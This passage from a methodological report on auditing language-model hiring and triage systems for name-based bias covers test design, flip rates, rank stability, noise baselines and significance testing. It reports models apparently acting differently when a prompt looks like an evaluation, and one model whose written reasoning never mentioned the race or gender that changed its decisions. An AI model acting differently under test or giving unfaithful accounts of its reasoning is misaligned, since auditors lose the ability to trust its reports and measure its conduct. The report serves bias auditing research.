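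The researchers list several limits besides the small number of applications and names. All the applications were synthetic and public, and names were the only sign of race or gender. The prompts were short, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. In an exploratory rerun on two models with reasoning on, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

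### Tests that are easy to recognise

A list of four identical applications under different names looks like a test of bias, and a model may respond to it differently from a real request. Lukk suggests this may be why the models divided the money equally. He also suggests that the prompts may resemble bias tests in the models' training data, or that the models may be right to treat people equally when nothing relevant distinguishes them. He doubts that the structure of the lists alone was responsible, because models almost never divided the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the hardship. But the cause of someone's hardship can be a reason to give them more or less, so that comparison does not rule out the third explanation.

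Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby lists are a better comparison, since a hobby is as irrelevant to the decision as a name. Their models tied the candidates in every matched list, including lists where only a hobby or neighbourhood varied, so the ties were not specific to race. When the researchers asked in a separate session what each request was for, the models described both kinds of matched list as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models tied the candidates because they recognised a test or because the texts were otherwise the same. Either way, an auditor who allows ties on a matched list cannot learn from it how the model would rank candidates who differ.

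Estimates of how often models recognize a bias test also depend on the form of the question. The 89% comes from asking models to answer in their own words, and in those answers they classed only 2% of disguised lists as bias tests. When they instead chose from a set of possible purposes, they picked the fairness test for 70% of disguised lists. The options evidently suggested that answer, because the models also picked it for 74% of the disguised lists that contained no racial contrast.

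Other experiments show that results can change when a prompt looks like a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias in a task about donations. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) reports that measured gender bias changes when prompts resemble bias tests. It attributes the change to the prompts' similarity to training examples and does not assume that the model knows it is being tested.

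The simplest precaution is to submit each version of an application in a separate session, so that the model never receives the two together. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models' responses never described an application shown on its own as a bias test. If the deployed system ranks candidates in groups, the auditor can place each version in an otherwise identical list of ordinary applicants.

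### Adding the details of a real job

Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring prompts included little more than the fact that an application was under review. An employer's prompt may also describe the company and how selective it is. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such details can change the result.

Researchers submitted real information technology résumés under different names, and every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, four open models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap grew to as much as 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. Details about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three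 commercial models that answered yes or no directly. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The pattern was similar for gender, usually with smaller gaps and in favour of women.

The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the mentions of diversity from Meta's description of its culture, so those phrases do not seem to explain the direction of the gaps. They also edited the open models' internal activations to neutralise the components associated with race and gender, which brought the gaps below 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and gender rather than to some other feature of the names. The models' written reasoning did not help to find the bias. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's race or gender reversed Claude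 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned either.

The yes-or-no format could account for some of the change between prompts, because an instruction to accept the top 10% moves the cutoff. If most candidates passed easily under the plain prompt, the same preference may have been present without affecting any decisions. A strict cutoff can also hide a preference by rejecting nearly everyone. Claude 4 Sonnet did this under the stricter instruction, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older version for that test. Collecting scores alongside the decisions would show whether the added details changed the preference or only the cutoff.

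No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between plain and detailed prompts. The closest, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), had five models rate 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format for jobs at fictional companies. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore gender made little difference, which supports the finding that such instructions are unreliable. But every prompt named a company, so the experiment cannot show how the company details affected the scores.

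Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in newer models, but they used the kind of plain prompt that had produced only small gaps in 2025. It is therefore unclear whether newer models react to company details as the 2025 models did.

### How far a result extends

An audit result applies only to the model, prompt and format that the auditor tested. An employer who switches from separate ratings to ranked lists, or adds a paragraph about company culture to the prompt, needs a new test. The auditor should publish the exact model version and the full prompt, and state whether the model could declare ties, how many candidates each request included and how they were ordered.

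If she doesn't know how employers will use the model, she should test several formats and report the result for each. Averaging them could be misleading, because an advantage in ratings and a penalty in rankings might average out to nearly zero, even though neither result is near zero.

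## Reading changes in scores, decisions and ranks

Once the system has judged both versions of every application, two reasonable summaries of the differences can suggest opposite conclusions. Suppose an auditor has $n$ pairs, with a man's name on version $a$ and a woman's on version $b$. For candidate $i$, the score shift is $d_i = s_i(b) - s_i(a)$, as before, and $r_i$ is the rank, counting from 1 at the top. Let $n_-$ be the number of candidates who reach the shortlist only under the man's name and $n_+$ the number who reach it only under the woman's. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of candidates in the top $K$ before and after the edit.

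| Measure | Formula | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score shift | $\frac{1}{n}\sum d_i$ | Shifts in opposite directions; whether anyone crosses the cutoff |
| Mean absolute score shift | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert d_i \rvert$ | Which name the system favours; whether anyone crosses the cutoff |
| Flip rate | $(n_- + n_+)/n$ | Which name the system favours |
| Net gap | $(n_+ - n_-)/n$ | Flips in opposite directions |
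| Mean signed rank change | $\frac{1}{n}\sum (r_i(b) - r_i(a))$ | Moves in opposite directions; how small a score difference caused them |
| Mean absolute rank change | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert r_i(b) - r_i(a) \rvert$ | Which name the system favours; whether the moves happened near the cutoff |
| Shortlist retention | $\lvert T_a \cap T_b \rvert / \lvert T_a \rvert$ | Who took the vacated places; movement within the shortlist |

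A positive rank change means that the candidate fell.

### Score shifts and the cutoff

If a change of name adds 5 points to half the applications and takes 5 from the other half, the mean score shift is zero and the mean absolute shift is 5. Neither figure shows whether any decision changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that has hired 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. A model trained on those records gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. With a much larger difference in scores, such as 0.95 for men and 0.55 for women, it would hire everyone.

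To find the affected candidates, an auditor therefore has to take the cutoff into account. An earlier version of Barach's method ignored it and measured bias as the share of a score's ingredients that came from protected features. On public income data, this share was worse than guessing at identifying which decisions flipped. When a decision that flipped was paired at random with one that did not, the flipped decision had the higher share only about 27% of the time, but it had the larger score shift about 96% of the time. A candidate far below the cutoff can owe much of a low score to protected features and still have no chance of a different result. An auditor who knows the cutoff needs neither measure, because she can check directly whether the two scores fall on opposite sides of it.

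### Flips that cancel and flips that do not

The invented results below come from two systems, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| | Flips in both directions | Flips in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted under both names | 240 | 240 |
| Shortlisted only under the man's name | 60 | 120 |
| Shortlisted only under the woman's name | 60 | 0 |
| Rejected under both names | 640 | 640 |
| **Flip rate** | **12%** | **12%** |
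| Selection rate, men's names | 30% | 36% |
| Selection rate, women's names | 30% | 24% |
| **Net gap** | **0** | **−12 points** |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The flip rate is the same for both systems, although only one of them consistently disadvantages women. The net gap reveals that difference, but an auditor who reported only the net gap would miss the 120 applications in the first system whose outcome changed with the name.

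Flips can cancel for at least two reasons. The system might favor men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, which calculating the net gap separately for each occupation would reveal. Similarly, the near-zero average gap between men and women in Kline and colleagues' experiment concealed firms that discriminated in opposite directions. Alternatively, the system's output might change unpredictably after any edit, which the auditor can check with repeated queries and benign edits.

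For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary contained three factual sentences and one that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same from name to name, while the assessments varied slightly, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. The researchers then had a language model make simulated hiring judgements. The assessments turned a consistent disadvantage into what the researchers call symmetric instability, in which the name affects the outcome without consistently favouring any group. They warn that conventional fairness audits might not detect it.

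Conversely, a benchmark that reduces its results to a flip rate can hide the direction of a bias. *HALF* (2025), which compares language models on several high-stakes tasks, bases each model's recruitment score on how often adding a demographic cue reverses the decision on a neutral application. Both systems in the table would get the same score if their flips were measured this way. Readers need the share of each group that the model admits, which *HALF* also reports, to see who gains and who loses.

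The flip rate is also insensitive when a system's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a system shortlists an application with probability $p$ under one name and $q$ under the other, and its answers are independent. The expected flip rate is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, this comes to 50%. But submitting the same name twice would also produce flips, in 50% of cases for the first name and 48% for the second, or 49% on average. A preference of 10 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by only one point. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, gives the rule that a difference of $\delta$ in probability adds $\delta^2$ to the expected flip rate. The net gap would average the full 10 points.

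Audits with more than two groups use similarly named measures that are not comparable to these. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each application six names, covering three racial groups and two genders. Their "mean absolute score difference" is the highest of the six scores minus the lowest, averaged over applications. This range grows with the number of groups even if the system treats everyone alike, because the highest and lowest of several randomly varying scores tend to be further apart when there are more scores. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the range of six scores is on average 2.25 times the absolute difference between two. Morla and colleagues say they mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity in an earlier draft.

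Decisions have the same problem. If a system shortlists 10% of applications at random, two versions of an application will receive different decisions 18% of the time, and six versions will receive a mix of decisions 47% of the time. An audit could report either figure as a "flip rate".

### Why a change of rank is weak evidence by itself

Suppose six candidates score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85, and the system deducts 0.025 for a woman's name. If the auditor puts a woman's name on the third candidate's application, the score drops to 0.855 and the candidate falls to fifth. If the scores had started at 0.90 and been 0.05 apart, the third candidate would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.775 and stayed third. The bias is the same in both lists. A candidate falls one place for each competitor whose score lies between the old score and the new one, so the change in rank depends on the other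 applicants as much as on the system.

*Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) calls a group of candidates with similar scores a dense region. In its invented ranking of computer science departments, the top department would drop to third if it had published four fewer papers on computer systems. It would drop to fourth only if it had published 17 fewer, because the top three departments have similar scores and the fourth is far behind. A small change of rank within a dense region is weak evidence about merit or about how strongly a system responds to a name.

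An auditor can make a rank change easier to interpret by reporting how closely the scores are spaced. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) proposes fitting a line to the scores, both for the top ten and for the whole list, and using its slope as a measure of stability. A shallow slope means small changes in score will reorder the list.

Another problem with averaging rank changes is that most of the movement may happen where it affects nobody. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) discusses Spearman's footrule, a standard measure that adds up the absolute changes in position across a list. Dividing it by the number of candidates gives the mean absolute rank change. The footrule treats every position alike, so a fall from 70th to 75th counts as much as one from 8th to 13th, although only the second removes a candidate from a shortlist of ten. The paper also discusses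 alternatives that give more weight to positions near the top or that register only changes in the top $K$.

A person's rank can also change when her score does not. In the example, the fourth and fifth candidates each rise one place because the third falls below them. If the auditor averages rank changes over the whole list, the average includes those two moves, and the three signed changes (+2, −1 and −1) add up to zero.

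### Editing one candidate or the whole list

Ranks also depend on how many applications the auditor edits. In the table, the six candidates are labelled A to F in order of their original scores. The system always deducts 0.025 for a woman's name, and the top four candidates make the shortlist.

| Applications with a woman's name | Resulting order | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D |
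| C only | A, B, D, E, C, F | A, B, D, E |
| All six | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D |
| B, D and F | A, C, B, E, D, F | A, C, B, E |

When every application carries a woman's name, every score falls by 0.025 and the order stays the same. An auditor who compared the first row with the third would find no rank changes, no flips and perfect retention. The result would be the same if the penalty were 0.25. But in the last row, where three women compete with three men, the 0.025 penalty drops D from the shortlist, leaving one woman on it instead of two.

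An online marketplace that runs an experiment usually wants to know what would happen if it changed every listing, but it tests the change on only some of them. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains that this often gives a biased estimate because the changed listings compete with the unchanged ones. Earlier studies found that the bias could be as large as the effect itself. A hiring auditor has the reverse problem, because she usually wants to know how a candidate fares against competitors from other groups, and changing every candidate on the list would mislead her.

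*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four embedding models while keeping the competitors fixed. It measured exclusion, the share of candidates in the top $K$ who drop out after an edit, which is one minus retention. With a shortlist of five, changing the name to one from another racial or gender group excluded candidates 45.75% of the time on average. For Mistral's model, the rate was 63.28% when a woman's name replaced a man's and 27.93% when a man's replaced a woman's, which suggests that the model favours men's names. The other three models had higher exclusion when a man's name replaced a woman's.

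Those two rates can differ only because the formula compares each edited résumé with the original scores of its competitors. If the researchers had compared a list of men's names with a list of women's, the rates would have been equal. For example, if two shortlists of five share three candidates, each is missing two of the other's, so the rate is the same in either direction. The high average does not measure bias, because Seshadri and colleagues found similar levels of exclusion when they replaced a name with another from the same group.

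A mixed pool can also give signed rank changes a clear meaning. In the part of *Small Changes, Big Impact* where language models scored résumés and drew up a shortlist, résumés with male markers ranked above those with female markers in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places. The résumés were ranked in the same list, so this gap is an advantage for men rather than just a reshuffling. But résumés that differ only in such markers are likely to have very similar scores, so even a small, consistent preference could produce a gap of that size.

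### The ManpowerGroup audit

An August 2026 audit by Yashwant and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. They ranked 100 base candidates for each of five jobs, first in a neutral version and then in nine variants with signs of gender, age, disability and other characteristics. The shortlist had ten places. They present the results as a worked example of their method, not as findings about a deployed product.

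| Measure | Range across the nine variants | Required to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score shift | +0.0013 to +0.0074 | No more than 0.02 in either direction | All pass |
| Mean absolute rank change | 4.30 to 5.33 places | No more than half the shortlist size | One borderline |
| Flip rate | 1.6% to 3.2% | No more than 5% | All pass |
| Shortlist retention | 0.84 to 0.92 | At least 0.80 | All pass |
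| "Impact ratio" | 0.84 to 0.92 | At least 0.80 | All pass |

The system ranked résumés only against others of the same variant. For example, it compared the 100 résumés of older women with a disability to one another, but not to the neutral résumés or those of another variant. The researchers chose this design so that a rank would reflect a candidate's position in an otherwise identical group, without comparisons of scores between variants. But this design, shown in the third row of the table of six candidates, determines several of the results in advance.

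The signed rank changes must average zero because every list contains the ranks 1 to 100, which add up to 5,050 in any order. One candidate can therefore rise only if others fall. The mean absolute rank change can be large, but it cannot show that a variant did worse than the neutral version.

Every variant also has the same selection rate, since ten of its 100 candidates always make the shortlist. The number who drop out must equal the number who come in, so the net gap is zero. The researchers report that 8% to 16% of shortlisted candidates dropped out and 0.9% to 1.8% of the others came in. Both ranges represent four to eight people, first out of the 50 shortlisted candidates and then out of the remaining 450.

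For the same reason, the flip rate follows directly from retention. If $R$ is the retention rate and $N$ the number of candidates per job,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{2K(1-R)}{N} = 0.2\,(1-R)$$

Retention of 0.84 gives a flip rate of 3.2%, and retention of 0.92 gives 1.6%, as reported. But the two measures have inconsistent pass marks. A flip rate of 5% corresponds to retention of 0.75, so a variant with retention of 0.77 would pass on flips and be borderline on retention. The flip rate also falls as the pool grows. With 1,000 candidates for ten places, the system could replace the entire shortlist and still pass on flips, because 20 flips out of 1,000 is 2%.

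The "impact ratio" is the most likely of these figures to mislead readers. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* uses the term in its usual sense, for a comparison of groups' selection rates, and also allows scoring rates. Yashwant and colleagues instead divide a variant's retention by that of the neutral version. The neutral version retains all of its own shortlist, so the divisor is 1 and the ratio equals the variant's retention. If the ratio were calculated from selection rates, it would be exactly 1 for every variant.

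Their ratio measures turnover on the shortlist. If an edit replaced three of the ten shortlisted candidates with three others from the same variant, the variant would score 0.70, below the four-fifths line, even though it still filled all ten places. If the system instead deducted the same number of points from every résumé in the variant, the ratio would be a perfect 1.00, however large the deduction. The researchers intended their group measures to help show whether a shift disadvantages a particular group, but this ratio cannot do that, and a passing score provides no reassurance about adverse selection.

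The mean score shift is more informative because the system scores each résumé separately, so the choice of competitors does not affect it. All nine shifts were small gains relative to the neutral résumé. The largest, +0.0074, was for the variant describing an older woman with a disability, and only this shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The same variant was the only one flagged on rank, with a mean absolute change of 5.33 places. The flag therefore marks the group whose average score rose the most, and it is not evidence that the system penalises older women with disabilities.

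The flag also depends on the shortlist size, because the researchers divide the rank change by it. For a shortlist of ten, a rank change of 5.33 gives 0.533, just above their limit of 0.50. If an employer shortlisted 11 people instead, the same rank change would give 0.485 and the variant would pass.

### The case for using several measures

Yashwant and colleagues argue from these results that an audit should not rely on a single number. Every variant passed on seven of their nine measures. Mean absolute rank change flagged one variant, and nDCG, which measures how close to the top the ranker places qualified candidates, flagged two variants and the neutral version. They point out that a measure based on shortlist membership cannot detect movement within the list. They also stress that stable scores do not guarantee stable ranks. Even the variant with a mean score shift of only +0.0013 moved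 candidates by more than four places on average.

That contrast is real, but the way the changes were averaged explains it more simply than a failure of score measures does. In this design, shifting every score by the same amount changes no ranks, so all rank changes must come from some candidates gaining more than the average and others less. These differences cancel in the mean score shift but not in the mean absolute rank change. The mean absolute score shift, or the spread of the individual shifts, would have been a fairer comparison and might have shown the same instability.

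The seven clean measures also provide less evidence than seven independent measures would. The flip rate, retention and the "impact ratio" are one measurement reported three times. Two others, recall and equal opportunity, depend on how many qualified candidates make a wider shortlist of 15. The published rates are consistent with 50 qualified candidates across the five jobs, so the largest equal opportunity gap, 0.04, amounts to two more qualified candidates making the shortlist in a variant than in the neutral version. A fixed alternating rule, not recruiters, determined which candidates were labelled qualified, so even these differences are little evidence about merit.

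Using several measures still makes sense, provided that they answer different questions. The mean score shift shows which version the system favours, the spread of the shifts shows how much individual candidates vary, and the flips, counted separately in each direction, show who gains or loses a place. None of these would have required more queries here. A cosine score doesn't depend on who else has applied, so the researchers could have used the 5,000 scores they already had to rank each edited résumé among the neutral ones, or to build lists in which several variants compete. With a language model that reads the candidates together, the auditor would have to submit the mixed lists for a new ranking.

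## Telling an effect of the attribute from noise

A score, decision or rank can change between two versions of an application even if the system ignores gender and race, because a language model's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of the text. The score shift for application $i$ therefore has three parts:

$$d_i = g_i + w_i + e_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the response to the group that the edit signals, $w_i$ is the response to the particular words that changed, and $e_i$ is random variation between runs. An auditor can learn the usual size of $e$ by submitting the same text repeatedly, and the usual size of $w$ by making benign edits. To estimate $g$, she averages the signed shifts over many applications and names, so that $w$ and $e$ mostly cancel.

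### Repeating the same request

Random variation can be large. When Morla and colleagues submitted identical applications two or three times, three Anthropic models gave the same score only 35% to 56% of the time. The researchers reached these models through software that did not let them set the temperature. Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran themselves at temperature zero, gave the same score 97.3% of the time. Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, because the order in which a processor groups and rounds its calculations can vary. In one check, three identical requests produced two different decisions.

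*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, recommends fixing the random seed or the other settings that control how a model picks its words. This removes much of the random variation between the outputs for the two versions, but a result from one seed may not hold for other seeds the deployed system will use. Repeating each request under ordinary settings avoids that problem but takes more computation.

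The auditor has to divide her budget between testing more applications and running each one more times. She needs at least two runs per application to estimate the noise. Morla and colleagues simulated their own test to see how often it would detect a shift in one group's scores equal to half the standard deviation of the noise. It detected the shift 97% of the time with either 50 applications run twice each or 36 applications run three times each. They recommend three runs per application because the total number of runs is nearly the same and the third run improves the estimate of the noise.

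Repeated runs measure random variation, but they cannot show whether the system would react to any small edit. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited language models that assign emergency patients a level of urgency. Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 0.4% of identical repeats and in 11.7% of cases when the patient's name and gender were changed. Random variation accounts for very little of the 11.7%, but some other small change to the text might have had the same effect.

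### Comparing the swap with a benign edit

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that auditors should always make this comparison. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis, and separately tested the effects of swapping the gender and of rewording part of one sentence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer after 14.9% of gender swaps and 14.1% of rewordings, a difference that chance could easily explain. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference is also small, but harder to explain by chance (p = 0.038).

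The benign edit must change about as much of the text as the swap does. In a separate test, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. A name swap changes only a word or two, so comparing it with a thorough rewrite would make a real effect look like ordinary sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword each text, up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens (the word fragments that models process) was within half a percentage point of the share changed by the swap. This succeeded for 98% of gender edits.

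They then reanalysed a published study of medical advice. It had 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, and four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant language and adding colourful language. Testing each combination of question and edit on two Llama models with five measures gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

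The five measures differ in how much they can detect. The flip rate, mutual information and the phi coefficient use only the final answers, the last two by measuring how closely the answers before and after the edit agree. The other two, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence, compare the probabilities that the model gave each answer. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the edit and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

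$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the divergence is about 0.02, while the flip rate stays at 0. In the researchers' simulations, the two divergences reliably detected moderate effects that the other three measures nearly always missed.

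Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with repeated runs of the unchanged text. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 the change was indistinguishable from the effect of rewording. They conclude that comparing edits only with repeated runs would greatly overcount real effects, though they note that the two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

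In one study, researchers found a clear effect of gender when they measured which way it shifted the models' answers. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio between the two professions' probabilities) by about 0.5, and the reverse swap raised them by the same amount. A drop of 0.5 would take an even chance down to 38%. Yet for the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did, because the models were nearly always so confident that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer.

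The method has several limits. A rewording can change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high and may cause the test to miss a real effect. The reanalysis of medical advice used only 100 cases. Calculating the two divergences requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers do not reveal. For these reasons, Yang and colleagues take a null result to mean that the test failed to distinguish the swap from a rewording, not that the attribute has no effect.

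### Sensitivity and directional bias

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, cites an earlier argument that nobody can reliably assess the fairness of an unstable model, because differences between groups may reflect the instability. This is a good reason to distrust an audit of a few résumés, but a weaker reason to distrust a large audit that records which way each decision changes, as an invented example shows. An auditor tests two systems on 1,000 applications each. In each system, a benign edit flips 141 decisions, and changing a man's name to a woman's flips 149.

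| | System one | System two |
|---|---|---|
| Flips after a benign edit | 141 | 141 |
| Flips after a name swap | 149 | 149 |
| Shortlisted only under the man's name | 75 | 120 |
| Shortlisted only under the woman's name | 74 | 29 |
| Net gap | −0.1 points | −9.1 points |

System two clearly favours men, but comparing flip rates does not distinguish it from system one, because both react to a name about as much as to any other edit. Random flips go in both directions, so instability makes the estimate of the gap between men and women less precise without pushing it towards either group. Over 1,000 pairs, random flips would leave a net gap with a standard error of only about 1.2 points.

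The evidence the auditor needs therefore depends on her claim. To claim that a system is especially sensitive to gender, she must show that it reacts more to gender than to a benign edit. She needs the average signed effect of changing gender, with its margin of error, to claim that the system favours men. The medical exam questions could not support a claim of favouritism, because no diagnosis is better for a patient in the way that being shortlisted is better for an applicant.

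In real audits, too, differences can be frequent or large without having a consistent direction, and the reverse. In Young and Matthews's audit, Nemotron-3-Super changed its urgency rating in 43.8% of pairs, the highest rate of five models, but the changes were almost evenly split between the sexes. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating less often but rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Morla and colleagues tested for direction by randomly shuffling the six group labels within each application 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data produced differences between group averages as large as the real ones. Four of their 34 combinations of model, task and prompt had a consistent order of groups, although the six scores were no further apart than expected by chance. In two others, the scores were unusually far apart but the order was not consistent.

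The distinction also weakens one of Yang and colleagues' null results. They reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios, by comparing 14 profiles with that of a 60-year-old white man. None of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from the effect of rewording. But all five measures ignore which group benefits, and the average shift in favour of Black people on the larger model was 1.00 log-odds, twice the effect in the biographies. A shift of that size would be significant in a signed test on 70 scenarios, even after correction for 14 contrasts, if its standard deviation between scenarios were below about 2.8. Yang and colleagues say their regression applies less directly here because every contrast uses the same reference profile. The auditor could still average the signed differences, and subtract the average effect of rewording to be safe.

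She would need that precaution because the effects of benign edits do not always cancel. In another reanalysis, Yang and colleagues gave an older model, GPT-2 Large, 50 cases of patients in pain. Adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment for all eight demographic groups. If an auditor compares original résumés with edited ones, such a change will look like bias. Editing in both directions, as in the biography experiment, solves the problem. Suppose $c$ is the effect of editing itself. If editing a woman's version shifts the score by $\beta + c$ and editing a man's version shifts it by $-\beta + c$, half the difference between the two shifts is $\beta$.

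### Effects of particular names

A consistent reaction to a particular name can survive all these controls. Suppose a system marks down anyone called Keisha because of something in its training data unrelated to race. The penalty will recur in every run, and a benign edit will not produce it. The only way to dilute it is to use more names.

The auditor can look for effects of individual names by swapping names within a group, such as one Black woman's name for another, or by leaving out one name at a time and recalculating. When Morla and colleagues left out single names, the average spread between the six scores in hiring changed by up to 3.29 points out of 100. They acknowledge that with five names per group they cannot separate the effect of a name from that of the group. Vohra and Ravikiran, however, found almost no variation between names, and leaving out any one of the 40 barely changed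 their main estimates. Neither check removes the effect of something all the names in a group share, such as an association with social class.

### McNemar's test

For yes-or-no decisions, the standard test of a net gap is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two versions received different decisions. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White name succeeded and $c$ the number in which only the Black name did. If the names made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. Gao and colleagues calculated

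$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

If the attribute had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The results for three of the fourteen models show how the test differs from a flip rate.

| Model | $b$ | $c$ | Discordant pairs | Gap in favour of White names | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points | 186 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 points | 0.5 |
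| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points | 47 |

GPT-oss-120b changed its decision five times as often as Gemma-4-31B, but only Gemma shows a clear preference.

Subtracting 1 in the formula is a continuity correction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the test has considerably less power with this correction than without it. The choice doesn't change the conclusion for the counts above, but it can matter in a small audit. With 14 pairs against 5, the statistic is 3.4 with the correction and 4.3 without it, so only the uncorrected result is significant.

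### Pairs that are not independent

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Auditors often violate this assumption by reusing the same résumé or job posting many times. Suppose an auditor puts 100 pairs of names on each of 12 résumés, and all 60 discordant pairs come from one résumé near the cutoff, 50 of them against women and 10 against men. Without the continuity correction, McNemar's statistic for the 1,200 pairs is 26.7, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But all of that evidence comes from one résumé, and the other 11 showed no effect.

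An adjusted test treats each résumé as one observation. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study in which each pair of people answered several questions, gives the formula

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

where $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the discordant pairs from résumé $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of pairs made from it. In the example, only one résumé contributes anything, so the top and bottom are equal and the statistic is 1, far from significant.

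Because Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, they drew whole postings at random, with replacement, 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time to see how much it varied. They also averaged the differences within each posting and tested the averages. Neither method changed their conclusions. An auditor must also account for names that recur across résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by including both names and profiles as sources of variation in their model.

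The same problem arises when an auditor averages over prompts. Karvonen and Marks averaged the gaps from four prompts and calculated the margin of error as if the four results were independent. Because all four prompts used the same résumés, the results were probably correlated, and the true margin may be wider. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be twice as wide.

### Testing many groups and models

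An audit that tests enough groups, jobs and models will find a statistically significant gap by chance. If no gaps existed and the tests were independent, Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 comparisons would have an 84% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial gaps, so the threshold becomes 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Two of the gaps in favour of Black names, in Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041), were significant before the correction but not after it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05k/m$, where $k$ is its place in the order, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. This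 keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5%, at least when the tests are independent.

Whether a result is significant depends on which tests the auditor counts together. Morla and colleagues report four significant results, but they would have reported six if they had followed the literal wording of their original plan, and three under a stricter correction. They changed the plan after noticing that it counted some data twice, and they disclosed the change. A vendor who wants to pass could exploit this freedom by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons until the one that matters is no longer significant, so the auditor should fix the list of tests before seeing any results.

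### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the gap that the auditor wants to detect and on how often the two versions receive different decisions. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, which compares two medical screening tests on the same patients, uses the standard formula for McNemar's test:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_d} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_d - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

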